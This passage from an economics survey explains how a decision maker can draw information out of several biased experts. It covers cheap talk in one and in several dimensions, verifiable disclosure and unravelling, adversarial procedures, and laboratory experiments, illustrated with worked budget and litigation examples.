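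The benefit disappears when the last speaker's bias reaches 1/2, or 60 million. For any need below 120 million, an official who wants 60 million less than the programme needs would rather see it get nothing than the right amount. If it needs 100 million, he wants 40 million, which is closer to zero than to 100 million. He would object to an honest figure as readily as to a false one, so his objection is no evidence of whether the head has lied. Krishna and Morgan call such experts extremists. They show that an extremist who speaks last adds nothing to what the first expert would reveal alone, and that two extremists reveal nothing.

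An extremist who speaks first can be very useful if a moderate follows. The official wants to cut the budget, but he cannot gain by understating the need because the head will correct his figure upward. The head's bias therefore makes the official's figure reliable, almost regardless of how biased the official is.

| Speaks first | Speaks last | What the minister can learn | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
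| Official, 10 million | Head, 10 million | every need below 100 million | 0.0004 |
| Official, 60 million | Head, 10 million | every need below 100 million | 0.0004 |
| Head, 10 million | Official, 60 million | no more than from the head alone | 0.028 |
| Official, 40 million | Head, 40 million | every need below 40 million | 0.025 |
| Official, 60 million | Head, 60 million | nothing | 0.083 |

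The second and third rows have the same two advisers in the opposite order, and the loss differs by a factor of 72. A minister who lets the more extreme adviser reply to the more moderate one, perhaps because he has more to object to, learns almost nothing of what she could have learned from the pair.

### When speaking in turn beats speaking at once

When each adviser speaks once and knows the exact need, simultaneous reports can reveal everything, but sequential reports cannot. Austen-Smith (1993), in *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, instead found sequential advice more informative. In his model, a legislature refers a bill to two specialist committees, either jointly or one after the other, and can choose any policy after hearing them.

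The difference comes from what the experts know. Krishna and Morgan's experts both observe the state directly, while Austen-Smith's committees each receive an imperfect signal with only two possible values. Each committee therefore knows something the other does not, and neither can distort its report slightly.

A small example, which is not from his paper, shows why this matters. Each adviser runs a separate trial that comes out "high" or "low", and the chance of "high" is the programme's need divided by 120 million. If the minister learns only one result, her best budget is 40 million after "low" and 80 million after "high". If she learns both, it is 30 million when neither is high, 60 million when one is, and 90 million when both are. The official wants 21 million less than the best estimate, and the head wants 10 million more. The official's trial has come out high.

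If the official is her only adviser, he will lie, because he wants 59 million, which is slightly closer to 40 million than to 80 million. He will also lie if he and the head report at the same time and the head is honest. A false "low" then cuts the budget by 30 million whatever the head has found, and the official prefers that to no cut because he wants a cut of 21 million.

Now suppose the official speaks first, and the head says something informative only after the official has said "high". After "low", nobody expects the head to be informative, so he has no reason to be, and the budget is 40 million. Lying by saying "low" now also hurts the official because it keeps the head's result from the minister. That result has a two-thirds chance of being high, in which case the official would want 69 million and get 40 million. His expected squared loss is 561 if he lies and 441 if he is honest,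 so he tells the truth. The minister's loss is about 0.049, compared with about 0.056 if the reports were simultaneous and she could learn only from the head.

Krishna and Morgan's model lacks this reason for honesty, because the official already knows everything the head could tell the minister. Speaking in turn is therefore more useful when advisers hold separate pieces of evidence than when they know the same facts and disagree about what to do.

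The ranking also changes with other assumptions. Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts* studies two perfectly informed experts whose biases are private. Simultaneous advice does best, followed by advice in turn. A hierarchy, in which the second expert can only block the first one's message or let it through, comes last, though two experts are still better than one. Evans and Reiche's *Sequential Communication* considers three possible decisions and two experts, only one of whom is biased, and finds that public advice in turn is always optimal. Sometimes the unbiased expert should go first in order to silence him, and the decision maker may prefer to replace him with a second biased expert. No rule about speaking order holds across all these models, so a decision maker has to ask first whether her advisers share the same information and whether she knows their biases.

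### Opponents who can strike a bargain

The self-serving test assumes that no change would please both experts. When opposed experts advise on a single quantity, this is true, because any change that pleases one displeases the other. Miura shows that the assumption fails when the decision has two parts, and illustrates this with taxes on wine and whisky. Two experts who disagree about the total tax on alcohol may still agree to shift some of it from one drink to the other.

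Suppose one expert wants the wine tax 10 pence below the right level and the whisky tax 5 pence below, while the other wants wine 5 pence above and whisky 10 pence above. So the experts want the combined tax to be 15 pence below and 15 pence above the right level, respectively. But if the wine tax is set 2 pence below the right level and the whisky tax 2 pence above, each expert's squared loss falls from 125 to 113. The first expert can therefore misreport in that direction, knowing that the second will answer with a figure that passes the test and leaves both better off. Miura proves that with two dimensions and an unlimited range of states, the original test supports full revelation only if the biases point in exactly opposite directions.

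He fixes this by making the test stricter. The decision maker also rejects the second expert's advice if it moves the decision in a direction the first expert would welcome, because an opponent who helps the first expert has probably compromised with him. With this addition, full revelation is possible whenever the two biases, drawn as arrows, are at least 90 degrees apart. At smaller angles it is impossible, whatever the decision maker believes. *Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full revelation when two experts speak in turn about several dimensions. According to Glynia, Kawai's approach suits a decision maker who can choose an action that neither expert has recommended, whereas in Miura's she always follows one of them.

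## Asking each expert about a different dimension

A second dimension can help the decision maker a great deal when the experts report at the same time, although it lets them bargain at her expense when they speak in turn. Battaglini proved in 2002 that if the state has at least two dimensions, and the two experts' biases do not lie along the same line, she can learn the state exactly, however large the biases are. She asks each expert a different question, chosen so that his bias gives him no reason to distort the answer.

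### Two programmes and two questions

The minister now has to fund both roads and railways. In units of 10 million, a state of (2, 3) means roads need 20 million and railways 30 million. Two advisers know both figures. The roads chief has a bias of (1, 0), so he wants 10 million more for roads than they need and exactly what railways need. The head of the transport department has a bias of (1, 1), so he wants 10 million more for each than it needs. Each adviser's loss is the squared distance between the pair of budgets the minister sets and the pair he wants.

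She asks the department head how much roads need, and the roads chief how much roads and railways need together. If both are honest, they answer 20 million and 50 million, so she gives 20 million to roads and the remaining 30 million to railways.

The roads chief cannot change the road budget, which depends only on the other expert's answer. If he inflates the total to 55 million, the extra 5 million goes to railways, where he wants nothing extra, so his loss rises from 100 to 125.

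The department head cannot change the total. If he says that roads need 25 million, the minister moves 5 million from railways to roads. He wants the same increase for both programmes, so this move raises his loss from 200 to 250. His loss rises by the same amount if he says 15 million, so he gains nothing by lying, and neither does the other adviser.

It makes sense to ask the department head about roads even though he wants to overspend on them, because he doesn't control the total and can raise the road budget only by taking money from the railways. The size of his bias makes no difference. If he wanted an extra 100 million for each programme, his loss would be 20,000 from telling the truth and 20,050 from telling the same lie.

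### Why the size of the bias drops out

Let b₁ and b₂ be the two biases, and let b·θ stand for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Expert i's loss from an action y is

|y − θ − bᵢ|² = |y − θ|² − 2bᵢ·(y − θ) + |bᵢ|²

The first term is the decision maker's own loss, and the last is a constant, so only the middle term can make expert i rank actions differently than she does. That term is zero for every action y with bᵢ·y = bᵢ·θ. If she knows bᵢ·θ and considers only actions that satisfy this equation, expert i ranks them exactly as she does.

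She gets that number from the other expert. Expert 2 reports b₁·θ, which is 2 in the example, and expert 1 reports b₂·θ, which is 2 + 3 = 5. Each expert reports the component of the state along the other's bias, which leaves him a choice on which he and the decision maker agree. The two numbers identify θ if the biases are not parallel.

The squared losses simplify the algebra, but Battaglini's theorem requires only smooth, strictly concave preferences. The result depends on the direction in which each expert's utility rises fastest from the decision maker's ideal point. Battaglini offered the theorem as an explanation for why the US Congress relies for information on committees whose members often hold much stronger views than the chamber as a whole. It implies that two extreme committees can fully inform the chamber if they are extreme in different directions.

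The scheme also works with the rare errors that prevented exact revelation in one dimension. Because the experts answer different questions, their answers cannot contradict each other, and every pair of numbers corresponds to a possible state. If errors are rare, the minister's best guess stays close to that state.

### Biases that lie along the same line

If both advisers had a bias of (1, 1), either could tell the minister honestly how much more one programme needs than the other, since neither is biased about that. But she would have to ask both of them for the total, which is again a problem in one dimension. The same happens if one has a bias of (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1). The construction depends on the experts' interests being independent, so it fails when they are exactly opposed as well as when they are identical.

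Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that when the biases point in exactly the same direction, the decision maker can still obtain full revelation by acting on whichever report is less far in that direction. This extends the rule of acting on the lower of two figures.

Battaglini stresses that his theorem holds even if the experts' biases are nearly parallel. In practice, the answers would then have to be very accurate. If the department head wanted 10 million extra for roads and only 1 million extra for railways, the minister would have to ask the roads chief for the road need plus a tenth of the railway need, which is 23 million. An error of 1 million in that answer would change the railway budget by 10 million.

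The advisers must also answer without hearing each other. Otherwise the first to speak can misreport to lead the second to a compromise both prefer, as with the taxes on wine and whisky. Battaglini shows that his scheme still works when the advisers speak in turn if their biases are at right angles, because the first speaker then has nothing to gain from the second's reply.

### Answers that cannot both be true

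The theorem assumes that the state could be any pair of numbers, including negative ones, but real budgets have limits. In Ambrus and Takahashi's example, a policymaker divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare. She asks a right-wing analyst, who favours the military, about education, and a left-wing analyst, who favours education, about the military. Their two figures may add up to more than the whole budget, in which case she needs a response that would punish whichever of them lied, as she does when reports conflict in one dimension.

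Suppose that roads and railways each need between zero and 120 million. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible whenever the lengths of the two biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between any two states, the same limit as in one dimension. Here that limit is about 85 million, and the advisers' biases have lengths of 10 and 14 million, which add up to only 24 million, so full revelation is possible.

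When biases can be arbitrarily large, the experts must share a least-liked state. An extremely biased roads chief dislikes every budget with no money for roads, and an extremely biased department head most dislikes a budget with no money for either programme. The minister's threat to fund nothing therefore works on both of them.

Now replace the department head with a railway enthusiast who wants to move money from roads to railways, a bias of (−1, 1). The outcome he likes least, 120 million for roads and nothing for railways, suits the roads chief very well. No threat deters both experts, so the minister cannot learn everything if their biases are large enough. Because the two biases are not parallel, Battaglini's construction would have worked if the budgets had no limits.

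If the set of possible states has a smooth edge, like a disc, experts share a least-liked state only when their biases point in exactly the same direction. Large independent biases therefore prevent full revelation, even though they are the best case when the state has no limits. Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that whether the state has limits matters more than how many dimensions it has.

They also object to threats that are out of proportion to the disagreement. Suppose small differences between reports can lead only to small changes in the decision, and the possible states form a two-dimensional set with a smooth edge. Then full revelation is impossible if the experts' biases differ in direction, however small those biases are. Under mild conditions, though, two experts whose biases are not exactly opposed can still convey some information, however large their biases are.

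### Not knowing which way an expert leans

The minister needs to know the directions of the biases, but not their sizes. Suppose she thinks the department head wants equal extra amounts for both programmes, but he actually wants 15 million extra for roads and 5 million for railways. If the roads chief honestly gives the total as 50 million, the head will say that roads need 25 million instead of 20 million. With a bias ten times as large in the same direction, he would overstate the road need by 50 million.

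In *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) study a decision maker who can choose only from a limited set of options. She knows that each expert's bias lies within some cone of directions, but not its exact direction or size. They find that a condition they call local deterrence is necessary and sufficient for full revelation. It concerns the edge of the feasible set, where she may have no choice available that would punish a liar.

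For example, suppose the roads chief and the railway enthusiast agree that railways need 40 million, but the chief says that roads need 30 million and the enthusiast says 25 million. The minister can budget 25 million for roads and 35 million for railways. If the chief lied, he has gained nothing for roads. If the enthusiast lied, he has taken 5 million from roads, but railways have lost 5 million too.

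If both experts say that railways need nothing, she must give roads no more than 25 million to avoid rewarding the chief. But that would reward the enthusiast unless she also cut the railway budget, which is already zero. The condition therefore requires that, at the relevant points on the edge, she can still make a small change that neither expert would welcome, whatever his exact bias. Meyer and colleagues prove that if she can deter small lies this way, she can also deter large ones.

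When the minister is unsure of the directions of the experts' biases, full revelation is possible exactly when it would be possible for each pair of directions taken separately. She might be expected to need much more room than this, because one response has to deter every possible type of expert. She can still learn everything if the department head might want any mixture of extra money for roads and railways, but not if he might be a railway enthusiast.

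Meyer and colleagues also give her a rule, the min rule, which applies the mildest punishment that deters both experts. If the two advisers always want more funding, she asks each of them for the figures for both programmes and budgets the lower figure for each programme. A small disagreement then leads to a small cut, which is a much more credible threat than funding nothing.

However, the rule does not account for what she should believe if she knows that experts make mistakes, because Meyer and colleagues assume that nobody expects mistakes. In one dimension, the min rule is to act on the lower report, and this rule fails Battaglini's test.

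### Answers that spill over

An expert's answer on one subject may also change what the decision maker believes about another. Suppose the minister can ask only the roads chief, who has no bias about railways. If roads and railways tend to need money in the same years, a high figure for railways will lead her to raise the road budget as well. Say she adds half a million to roads for every million he reports for railways. If an honest answer would lead her to the true road need, he does best to overstate the railway need by 4 million, accepting some waste on railways to get more money for roads.

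In Battaglini's construction, the second expert prevents this by giving an exact answer that fixes the road budget, so the chief can't affect it. But if the second expert's answer is noisy, the minister has reason to let the chief's figure influence both budgets, and the chief is tempted again.

Levy and Razin's *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* finds that, even with several dimensions, a single expert whose interests conflict strongly with the decision maker's can influence her only under knife-edge assumptions. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) cites a 2007 paper by Levy and Razin for the finding that Battaglini's fully revealing equilibrium does not survive noise in what the experts observe, under an information structure different from his. So the scheme can withstand a rare, complete mistake, but not necessarily constant imprecision.

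### Experts who know only their own field

Battaglini opens with an example from Austen-Smith, the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. If each side understood both subjects and exaggerated only the effects it cared about, the House should have asked the environmentalists about jobs and the car makers about health.

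McGee and Yang (2013), in *Cheap talk with two senders and complementary information*, consider experts who lack this knowledge. A chief executive chooses the size of a factory. Her marketing manager knows only the demand for the product, and her production manager knows only how efficiently the firm can make it. The best size is demand multiplied by efficiency, and each manager wants a factory larger or smaller than that by a fixed amount. Because there is only one decision, she cannot leave each manager a separate choice on which she and that manager agree. Both managers then report only an interval that contains what they know, like Crawford and Sobel's single expert.

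The managers still help each other to be honest. If the marketing manager inflates demand, the effect on the factory depends on the efficiency figure by which the chief executive multiplies it. The more precisely the production manager reports, the more that figure varies, and the riskier exaggeration becomes for someone with squared losses. In McGee and Yang's equilibria, each interval differs in length from the one before by

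4bᵢ × E(θⱼ)/E(mⱼ²)

where mⱼ is the chief executive's estimate of the other manager's quantity after hearing his report. If both quantities are uniform between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 2 when the other manager reveals nothing and would be 1.5 if he revealed everything.

If each manager has a bias of 1/12, both can say whether their quantity is above about 0.21, which reduces the chief executive's expected loss from 0.049 to 0.026. It makes no difference whether they want to push the size of the factory in the same direction or in opposite directions. Consulting a second expert therefore helps, but the managers are still far from revealing everything they know.

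### What people do with two dimensions

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's construction with a state made up of two compass headings, each on its own circle. A circle has no edge, so the experts could not give impossible answers. Two experts saw both headings, and each recommended one heading per circle. The decision maker, who knew the biases, then chose. The three treatments differed only in the orientation of the biases, which were always at right angles and about 60 degrees in size, so she could in theory learn the exact state in every treatment.

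In Vespa and Wilson's simplest treatment, each expert was unbiased on one circle, so the decision maker only had to follow each expert's advice on that circle. Just under a quarter of choices matched the exact state, out of 129,600 possibilities, and many others came close. When Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases so that both experts were biased on both circles, choices no longer resembled what full revelation would produce. Decision makers extracted less information as the rotation increased.

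The experts behaved much the same throughout. Most exaggerated the true state in the direction of their own bias, and a decision maker can correct for this if she uses both headings recommended by each expert. In the fully rotated treatment, one expert wants the first heading lower and the second higher by equal amounts, and the other wants both higher. If the true headings are 100 and 200, the experts might recommend (70, 230) and (150, 250). Their recommendations average 110 on the first circle and differ by 20 on the second, so subtracting half that difference from the average gives the true first heading, 100. They average 240 on the second circle and differ by 80 on the first, so the same method gives the true second heading, 200.

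Decision makers instead treated the circles as two unrelated problems. When the experts were biased in opposite directions, they took a weighted average. When both were biased in the same direction, they commonly took the less exaggerated figure and corrected it by a fixed amount. These methods are sensible for each problem alone, but they ignore the information that one circle provides about the other.

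Lai and colleagues used a much simpler state, either left or right and either up or down, with 492 participants in Taiwan. Two experts each recommended one of the four combinations, and the decision maker earned the most by matching the state. In the basic game, expert 1 had reason to be honest about left and right, and expert 2 about up and down. In some states, however, this was true only if the probability that the other expert was honest was at least 9/13, or about 69%. In a second version, each expert's interest on his own question matched the decision maker's regardless of what the other expert did.

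| Treatment | How often decision makers found the state, last 30 of 50 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| One expert, basic payoffs | 39% |
| Two experts, basic payoffs | 48% |
| One expert, interests always matched on his question | 45% |
| Two experts, interests always matched on their own questions | 73% |
| Two experts, basic payoffs, each limited to his own question | 84% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. A second expert helped in both versions, but only modestly in the basic game, where honesty depended on trust in the other expert. When the state was left and up, expert 1 said "left" 89% of the time and expert 2 said "up" 80% of the time. But when it was left and down, expert 1 recommended his own favourite, right and up, 47% of the time and the true combination only 26%.

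Decision makers sometimes rewarded this lie. When expert 1 said "right, up" and expert 2 said "left, down", decision makers should have followed each expert on his own question and chosen right and down, which would have given expert 1 nothing. They did so 52% of the time, but 33% of the time they chose expert 1's favourite outcome, which gave him 60 points. A one-in-three chance of 60 points was worth as much as the 20 points he could expect from honesty. In the version with matched interests, decision makers who received the same pair of messages chose right and down 80% of the time.

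Limiting each expert to his own question removed most of the difficulty. It worked just as well when expert 1's question was unnatural. In a relabelled game, he had to say which diagonal of the two-by-two table contained the state, and success rose from 46% with full recommendations to 84% with single answers. Vespa and Wilson's participants failed when they had to combine the issues themselves. A minister advised by a roads chief and a department head would therefore do better to ask one for the total and the other for the road figure than to collect two complete budgets and try to correct them.

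Limits on the state caused problems in the laboratory as well as in theory. Lai and colleagues removed the combination of right and down, so that "right" from one expert and "down" from the other could no longer both be true. Success, by a stricter measure that also took the messages into account, fell from 84% to 50%. To keep the experts honest, decision makers would have had to respond to the impossible pair by choosing left and up, against both messages, at least 80% of the time. Decision makers did not do this, so the experts had a reason to lie.

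## Evidence that experts can hide but not forge

The experts so far could say anything. Suppose instead that the programme head holds audited accounts that show whether the programme needs 0, 30, 60, 90 or 120 million, with each amount equally likely. He can show them to the minister or claim to have none, but he cannot alter them. He wants the largest budget he can get. In a cheap talk game such an adviser would be useless, but here the minister can learn the exact need from him alone.

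If the minister answered silence with the average budget, 60 million, a head whose accounts show a need for 90 or 120 million would produce them. The heads who stayed silent would then need 0, 30 or 60 million, an average of 30 million, so a head who needs 60 million would produce his accounts too. That would leave 0 and 30 million, an average of 15 million, so a head who needs 30 million would also produce his. Only a head whose programme needs nothing stays silent, and the minister budgets nothing for him. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others worked it out around 1980.

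A minister this sceptical gains nothing from a second expert, but she can be this sceptical only if she knows what her adviser wants. The treasury official would hide high figures and show low ones, so she would infer from his silence that the figure is 120 million. If her adviser is equally likely to be someone who hides high figures or someone who hides low ones, she can infer nothing from silence.

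She also has to know that he has the accounts. If there is only an even chance that he does, she can't treat silence as an admission, because a head with no accounts is silent too. Her best budget after silence is then about 47 million, so a head who needs 60 million or more shows his accounts, and one who needs 0 or 30 million hides them. Even if the chance is nine in ten, a head whose programme needs nothing gets 21 million by staying silent.

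The minister is nonetheless as sceptical as she can reasonably be. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when disclosure is free, the expert's equilibrium cutoff leads to the least favourable inference from silence that any cutoff could justify. In the example, silence would get him 50 million if he hid only a need of zero, and 49 million if he also hid a need of 60 million.

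### Opposed parties before a naive judge

Competition between experts can replace much of the knowledge a decision maker would otherwise need. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when competition among parties with verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the parties' interests and the relevant variables may not need competition. An unsophisticated one can sometimes rely on competition instead, provided that the parties' interests are opposed enough that, for every mistaken decision, some informed party would gain by revealing the truth.

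Take a customer who is suing a builder over a leaking roof. There are three documents, and both sides have copies of all of them:

- a repair invoice, which adds £30,000 to the damages;
- photographs of ruined furniture, which add £20,000;
- an email in which the customer turned down a waterproof lining, which takes off £15,000.

The correct award is £35,000. The judge is naive, meaning that she adds up the documents she sees and draws no conclusion from what is missing. If only the customer could produce documents, she would award £50,000, and if only the builder could, she would award nothing.

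When both parties are in court, one of them will correct any mistaken award. If the award is below £35,000, the invoice or the photographs must be missing, and the customer will produce them. If it is above £35,000, the email must be missing, and the builder will produce it. The judge reaches the right figure without knowing what each party wants or which documents exist.

The argument fails when both parties prefer the same mistake. Suppose the builder's insurer has to pay the damages unless the builder knowingly used cracked tiles, and a letter in both parties' files proves that he did. If the judge saw the letter, the builder would have to pay the damages himself, and he is nearly bankrupt. He wants the letter hidden, and so does the customer, who would rather collect from the insurer. The naive judge therefore orders the insurer to pay. Only the insurer would gain by correcting her, but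 it is not in court and has no copy of the letter.

A sceptical judge could still avoid this mistake by refusing to charge the insurer until someone proved that the tiles were sound. But she would have to know that the condition of the tiles mattered and that proof would exist if they were sound. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings the decision maker needs both competition and scepticism. They also find that competition can be enough, even if she is unsophisticated, when she aims to advance the parties' own welfare. If she wants the greatest total benefit for the parties, for example, any decision that falls short of it leaves at least one party worse off than the best decision would, and that party has a reason to correct her. This result doesn't cover the insurer's case because the loss falls on someone who is not a party.

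### How much the parties must be able to prove

In the example, the parties could prove everything that mattered. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of their claims. They looked for rules that lead the decision maker to the truth even if she knows very little about the parties' preferences or strategies. If she knows only that those preferences conflict, little proof is enough, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion.

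A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the award can be anything from zero to £50,000, and that nobody can prove the right figure but a surveyor can disprove a wrong one. One party names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless the other party disproves it, in which case she accepts whatever figure that other party names instead.

If the customer opens with £45,000, the builder disproves it and says zero, and the customer gets nothing. The builder cannot disprove £35,000, the correct figure, so the customer names it. The same rule works if the builder speaks first, since the customer would answer a false £20,000 by disproving it and asking for £50,000. The judge needs to know only that they disagree, not which of them wants the higher award.

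In Krishna and Morgan's debates, experts could say anything without proof, so the minister had to work out whether an objection was self-serving. Here a successful objection always exposes a lie, because nobody can disprove a true figure. The judge would sometimes accept a wildly wrong award after a lie, and that prospect stops anyone from lying. If both parties preferred £45,000 to the correct figure, neither would object.

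### Parties who may have nothing to show

Real litigants often lack evidence, so their silence is ambiguous. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both sides with one who investigates for himself. Shin found that hearing both sides is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because it lets the arbitrator allocate the burden of proof.

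In a simpler example than Shin's model, the builder and the customer are equally likely to be at fault. The customer has an 80% chance of having proof of who is at fault, and the builder has a 40% chance. Each shows his proof only when it helps him.

Suppose neither party shows any proof. This would happen 20% of the time if the builder were at fault, because the customer usually has proof, and 60% of the time if the customer were at fault. The customer is therefore three times as likely as the builder to be at fault, and the arbitrator should rule for the builder. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, who was more likely to have evidence. The arbitrator then errs only when the builder is at fault and the customer has no proof, which is 10% of all cases. If he investigated alone with a 60% chance of finding proof, the average of the parties' chances, and guessed when he found none,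 he would err in 20% of cases.

Shin's 1996 working paper attributes the advantage to the increasing returns of a party's information, which an arbitrator's own information lacks. In the example, raising the customer's chance of having proof does not help the arbitrator until it passes the builder's 40%. After that, every extra 10 points reduces the arbitrator's chance of error by 5 points. But if both parties have a 60% chance of having proof, the arbitrator learns nothing about who is at fault when neither presents any, and in this simple version he does no better than by investigating. He also needs to know which party is more likely to have evidence, so he cannot be as naive as the judge who only added up documents.

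### Choosing a panel

When experts can hide evidence but not forge it, a decision maker may do best with experts who share the same extreme agenda, even though it seems obvious to choose them from opposite sides. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) found this in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*. In their model, each expert may or may not have observed the state, and one who has can pretend he hasn't but cannot misreport it. Each has an agenda, a decision he wants whatever the state is. The decision maker can also be worse off when an expert becomes more likely to be informed.

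Two experts on the same side can be the better panel, as the example of the minister and the accounts shows. Suppose each adviser independently has a 50% chance of having the accounts, and the minister can consult either a second head or the official alongside the first head.

| Who may have the accounts | Budget if nobody shows them | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 60 million | 42 million |
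| One head | 47 million | 35 million |
| A head and the official | 60 million | 30 million |
| Two heads | 35 million | 28 million |

Two heads act like one head with a 75% chance of having the accounts. They are more likely to reveal a high need, and their silence is strong evidence of a low one. With a head and an official, silence is not evidence either way, because the head may be hiding a low figure or the official a high one. The minister therefore goes back to her estimate of 60 million. This leaves the head no reason to reveal a need of 60 million, though he would have revealed it as her only adviser.

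Kartik and colleagues prove a general version of this. When two opposed experts may hold the same evidence and disclosure is free, each discloses strictly less than he would alone. In the example, the pair is still better than the head alone, because the official reveals low figures that the head would hide. But some decision makers, such as a minister who cared only about recognising a need of exactly 60 million, would do better to hear the head alone.

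This differs from the case of the leaking roof, where opposed parties revealed everything, because both litigants there certainly had every document. When either side may lack a document, the party harmed by a mistake may be unable to correct it, and each side can withhold what it has because its silence could mean that it has nothing.

### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

Experts often hold different evidence about the same question, and *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* focuses on this case. In its model, the state is either 0 or 1. Each expert may have a signal about the state, and the two experts' signals have independent errors. Each expert wants to push the decision maker's belief as high, or as low, as possible. An expert with a signal can show it or claim to have none.

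An expert may face costs for showing evidence, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret, and also for hiding it. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In the model, only the difference between the two costs matters.

If experts can disclose or hide evidence at no cost, adding a second expert doesn't change what the first one discloses. Each expert wants his own message to leave the decision maker with the belief most favourable to him, whatever she then hears from the other. She still gets the same evidence from the first expert, plus whatever the second one shows, so she is strictly better off.

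Costs change this because they make the decision maker's belief differ from the expert's when the expert stays silent. Suppose a regulator is judging whether a bridge is safe. The builder gains one point for each percentage point of probability she assigns to the bridge being safe. If he shows no test result, she puts that probability at 40%.

Suppose first that showing a result reduces the builder's payoff by 10 points. If his test indicates a 50% chance, he is indifferent, since he gets 50 − 10 = 40 points by showing it and 40 by staying silent. Now suppose an inspector will also report. The builder believes the chance is 50%, so he expects the inspector's evidence, on average, to raise the regulator's estimate from 40% towards 50%, perhaps to 45%. He now expects 45 points from silence and still 40 from disclosure, so he hides the test.

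Suppose instead that a builder loses 10 points for hiding a result. A builder is now indifferent if his test puts the chance at only 30%, since by hiding it he gets 40 − 10 = 30 points. But he expects the inspector's evidence to lower the regulator's estimate towards 30%, perhaps to 35%. He would then get 35 − 10 = 25 points by hiding the test and 30 by showing it, so he shows it.

The step about the inspector rests on a theorem that Kartik, Lee and Suen proved in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*. When two people disagree, each expects further evidence to move the other's view closer to his own on average, and expects more informative evidence to move it further. So when the inspector discloses more, the builder discloses less if disclosure is costly and more if concealment is costly. Economists call the disclosures strategic substitutes in the first case and strategic complements in the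 second.

In this calculation, the builder considers only how informative the inspector's evidence will be, not what the inspector wants. A rival firm that wanted the regulator to think the bridge unsafe would face the same incentives in reverse. The results are similar even if the regulator does not know which way an expert leans. So when experts hold separate evidence, the costs determine whether a second expert encourages or discourages disclosure, and opposition between the two does not change the direction of that effect. But opposition matters a great deal when they hold the same evidence, as in the minister's panel.

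### An added expert who does harm

When hiding evidence is costly, adding an expert always helps the decision maker, because the new expert brings evidence of his own and induces the others to disclose more. When disclosing it is costly, the new expert still brings evidence but induces the others to disclose less, and Kartik and colleagues construct a case in which the decision maker is worse off.

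Each expert has an 80% chance of being informed. An informed expert has a 30% chance of holding conclusive evidence; otherwise, he holds weaker evidence that points to the true state 70% of the time. Disclosing evidence lowers an expert's payoff by 0.36, on a scale where moving the decision maker from certainty of one state to certainty of the other is worth 1. The decision maker again has squared losses, so her expected loss without advice would be 0.25.

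A single expert who wants the decision maker's belief to be high gets a payoff of 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34 from showing his weaker favourable evidence. Silence would leave her belief at about 0.31, so he shows it. He also shows conclusive favourable evidence, and her expected loss is 0.1864.

When an expert with the opposite bias is added, the only equilibrium is for both experts to hide their weaker evidence and show only conclusive evidence in their favour. If neither shows anything, the decision maker stays at 0.5, so an expert with weaker favourable evidence expects 0.464 from silence, compared with 0.34 from showing it. The decision maker's expected loss rises to 0.19 because she gains some conclusive evidence from the new expert but loses all the weaker evidence from the old one.

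The loss rises by only about 2%, so the example proves that harm is possible but doesn't suggest that it is large or common. Oddly, raising the cost of disclosure to 0.38 can help the decision maker. There is then an equilibrium in which one expert stops disclosing and the other goes back to showing his weaker evidence, which returns the loss to 0.1864. A variant of the example with different numbers shows that experts with the same bias can also do harm together.

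Kartik and colleagues think these results qualify the case for adversarial procedures, including Shin's, because disclosure is expensive in litigation. By the same reasoning, a decision maker might do better to refuse any free but limited source of extra information if her expert finds disclosure costly. The results depend on the experts' payoffs rising in proportion to her belief. With some other payoffs, the effects of the two kinds of cost are reversed.

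### Competing disclosers in the laboratory

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested unravelling with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either revealed it truthfully or left it blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone played 30 rounds without feedback.

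In the competition treatment, two senders each had their own number. The receiver guessed both numbers and then chose the sender she preferred. The computer selected that sender with 75% probability and the other with 25% probability. Only the selected sender was paid, so senders had a reason to make themselves attractive to the receiver.

| Number drawn | Revealed by a single sender | Revealed by competing senders |
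| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it, even without a competitor. Single senders revealed much less than this, mainly because they hid 2s and 3s. Competition significantly increased disclosure of 2s, 3s and 4s, and the average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62.

Receivers' guesses about hidden numbers did not differ significantly between the treatments, although Sheth had expected receivers to become more suspicious of a blank message when they saw it beside a revealed number. Receivers underestimated how often senders revealed middling and high numbers, so they overestimated the numbers that senders hid. They still earned more under competition, simply because they saw more of the numbers.

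The experiment supports the idea that competition can help a naive decision maker, but the mechanism differs from the one in the leaking roof example. Sheth's senders could not reveal each other's numbers, so neither could correct a mistake that the other wanted the receiver to make. They disclosed more because the receiver might not choose a sender who stayed silent. Two advisers who hold the same accounts have no such reason to disclose if the minister will hear both of them whatever they say.

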